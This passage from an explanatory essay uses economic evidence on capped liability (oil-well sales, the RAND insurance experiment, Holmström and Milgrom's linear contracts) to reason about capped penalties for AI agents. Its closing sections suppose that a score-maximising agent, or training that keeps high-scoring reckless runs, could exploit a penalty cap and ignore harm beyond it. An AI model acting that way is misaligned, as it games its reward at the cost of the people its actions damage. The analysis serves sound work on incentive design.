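A firm can also pass a liability to somebody with less to lose. For example, a large firm can avoid the cost of sealing an oil or gas well at the end of its life, typically $20,000 to $180,000, by selling the well to a buyer that will go bankrupt first. A study summarized in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later than those that had not, and wells sold to small firms were especially unlikely to be sealed. Small firms may also have honest reasons to buy old wells, since their lower running costs can keep a poor well profitable for longer.

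### Patients who have reached the yearly maximum

Health insurance shows how far ahead people look. Many plans cap what a patient pays in a year, much as a penalty can be capped, although medical care isn't a harm and may greatly benefit the patient.

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, begun in the United States in the 1970s, randomly assigned families to plans that charged them between nothing and 95% of the price of their care, up to a yearly maximum. Manning, Newhouse and colleagues (1987) found that people on the plan with the highest charges spent about 31% less on care than people who got it free. Because the assignment was random, differences in health can't easily explain the result.

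That comparison shows that price matters, but not how people respond to reaching the maximum. Comparing their use of care before and after they reach it would mislead, because people reach the maximum by being ill, and ill people need more care whatever it costs. The change in monthly use that Lin and Sacks found, mentioned earlier, is better evidence.

It is harder to test whether patients respond before they reach the maximum, since those who expect to reach it are usually also less healthy. To avoid this problem, Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues compared employees who joined the same plan at different times of year in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*. Everyone paid the same price for a first doctor visit, but those who joined late had less time to reach the point where care became cheaper. Suppose care is free after a deductible, and someone who joins in January has a 60% chance of reaching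 it, while someone who joins in October has a 15% chance. A $100 visit then effectively costs the first person $40 and the second $85.

The two groups used different amounts of care at first, which would not have happened if everyone had considered only the current price, so at least some people were looking ahead. Using additional data from the RAND experiment, Aron-Dine and colleagues estimated that the response may be much weaker than full foresight would produce, but still large enough to significantly affect how much care people use in a year.

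Partial foresight can make a capped penalty less dangerous. A delivery agent that considers only the listed price always chooses the careful route and reaches the cap only if it has an accident, whereas one that plans all ten jobs together is reckless from the first job. Evidence from shortsighted people may therefore understate how recklessly an agent that plans well would behave before it reaches a cap.

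### The case for a constant rate

In their 1987 paper, *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how an employer should pay someone who acts repeatedly and can see the results so far. They gave conditions under which the best contract is a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of output.

Suppose a salesperson gets a $1,000 bonus for 100 sales in a year. If they reach 100 in October, they gain nothing from further sales that year. If they have only 40 in late November, the bonus is out of reach and they may stop trying. A commission of $10 per sale also costs the employer $1,000 for 100 sales, but the salesperson earns $10 from each sale, however many they have already made.

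When an employer penalizes only results below a threshold, a worker who can watch the results come in can relax while the total is comfortably above it and work hard only when it gets close. Thresholds can look more attractive if the worker chooses how hard to work only once. The employer could pay a flat wage and threaten a severe penalty for a very bad result. A diligent worker would almost never receive the penalty, so the employer would get high effort without making pay depend much on luck.

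Holmström and Milgrom's proof relies on several assumptions:

- The worker's attitude to risk doesn't depend on how much they have already earned, and their effort has a cost equivalent to money.
- Effort changes the average result but not how much luck affects it, and it works equally well at every moment, whatever has happened before.
- The worker sees the results as they arrive, and the employer pays at the end.
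- Pay has no lower limit, so the worker can owe money after bad results.

Under these conditions, the worker and employer face the same problem at every moment, apart from the money already earned, which doesn't affect the worker's choices. The best incentive is therefore the same throughout, and adding up a constant incentive gives pay that rises in a straight line with total output. If the cost of effort e is ce²/2, the best rate is

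β = 1 ÷ (1 + rcσ²)

where β is the worker's share of each extra dollar of output, r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance due to luck. If rcσ² is 1, the worker should keep half of each extra dollar. If the worker doesn't mind risk at all, r is zero and they should keep the whole dollar.

An uncapped penalty on harm is the same kind of contract, with harm in place of output. For an agent that maximizes its expected score, r is zero, so the formula gives no reason to penalize it by less than the full value of the harm. The assumption of unlimited losses is also easier to satisfy for such an agent than for a firm, because nobody has to find money when a score falls. Its designer may still want a cap to keep training stable, but doesn't need one to protect the agent from bankruptcy.

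The result doesn't imply that a constant price is best for every agent, because Holmström and Milgrom's worker can't choose how risky the results are. A delivery agent can choose a riskier route as well as a slower one. The penalty also has to be proportional to the actual damage. If a second leak into the same river does ten times as much damage as the first, the penalty for it should be ten times as high.

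### Conscience, habit and training

Any decision-maker whose loss equals the damage up to a fixed limit has the same incentive, whether it is a subsidiary with few assets or a program with a capped penalty. How strongly it responds depends on what else influences its choices. Conscience or habit can restrain a burglar or a plant manager, but not an agent that acts only to maximize its score. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up similar restraints, but studies of people can't show how well these would persist through training that rewards the agent for ignoring harm.

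People can also respond to a new law as soon as they hear about it, whereas an agent shaped by trial and error may never discover what a cap allows. But the agent can exploit the cap without understanding it. In Texas, part of the improvement came from careless drillers leaving the market, which didn't require the remaining firms to decide anything differently. Training similarly keeps whatever behavior scores well, so if reckless runs score higher under a capped penalty, it can produce a reckless agent that has never worked out that harm beyond the cap adds no penalty.
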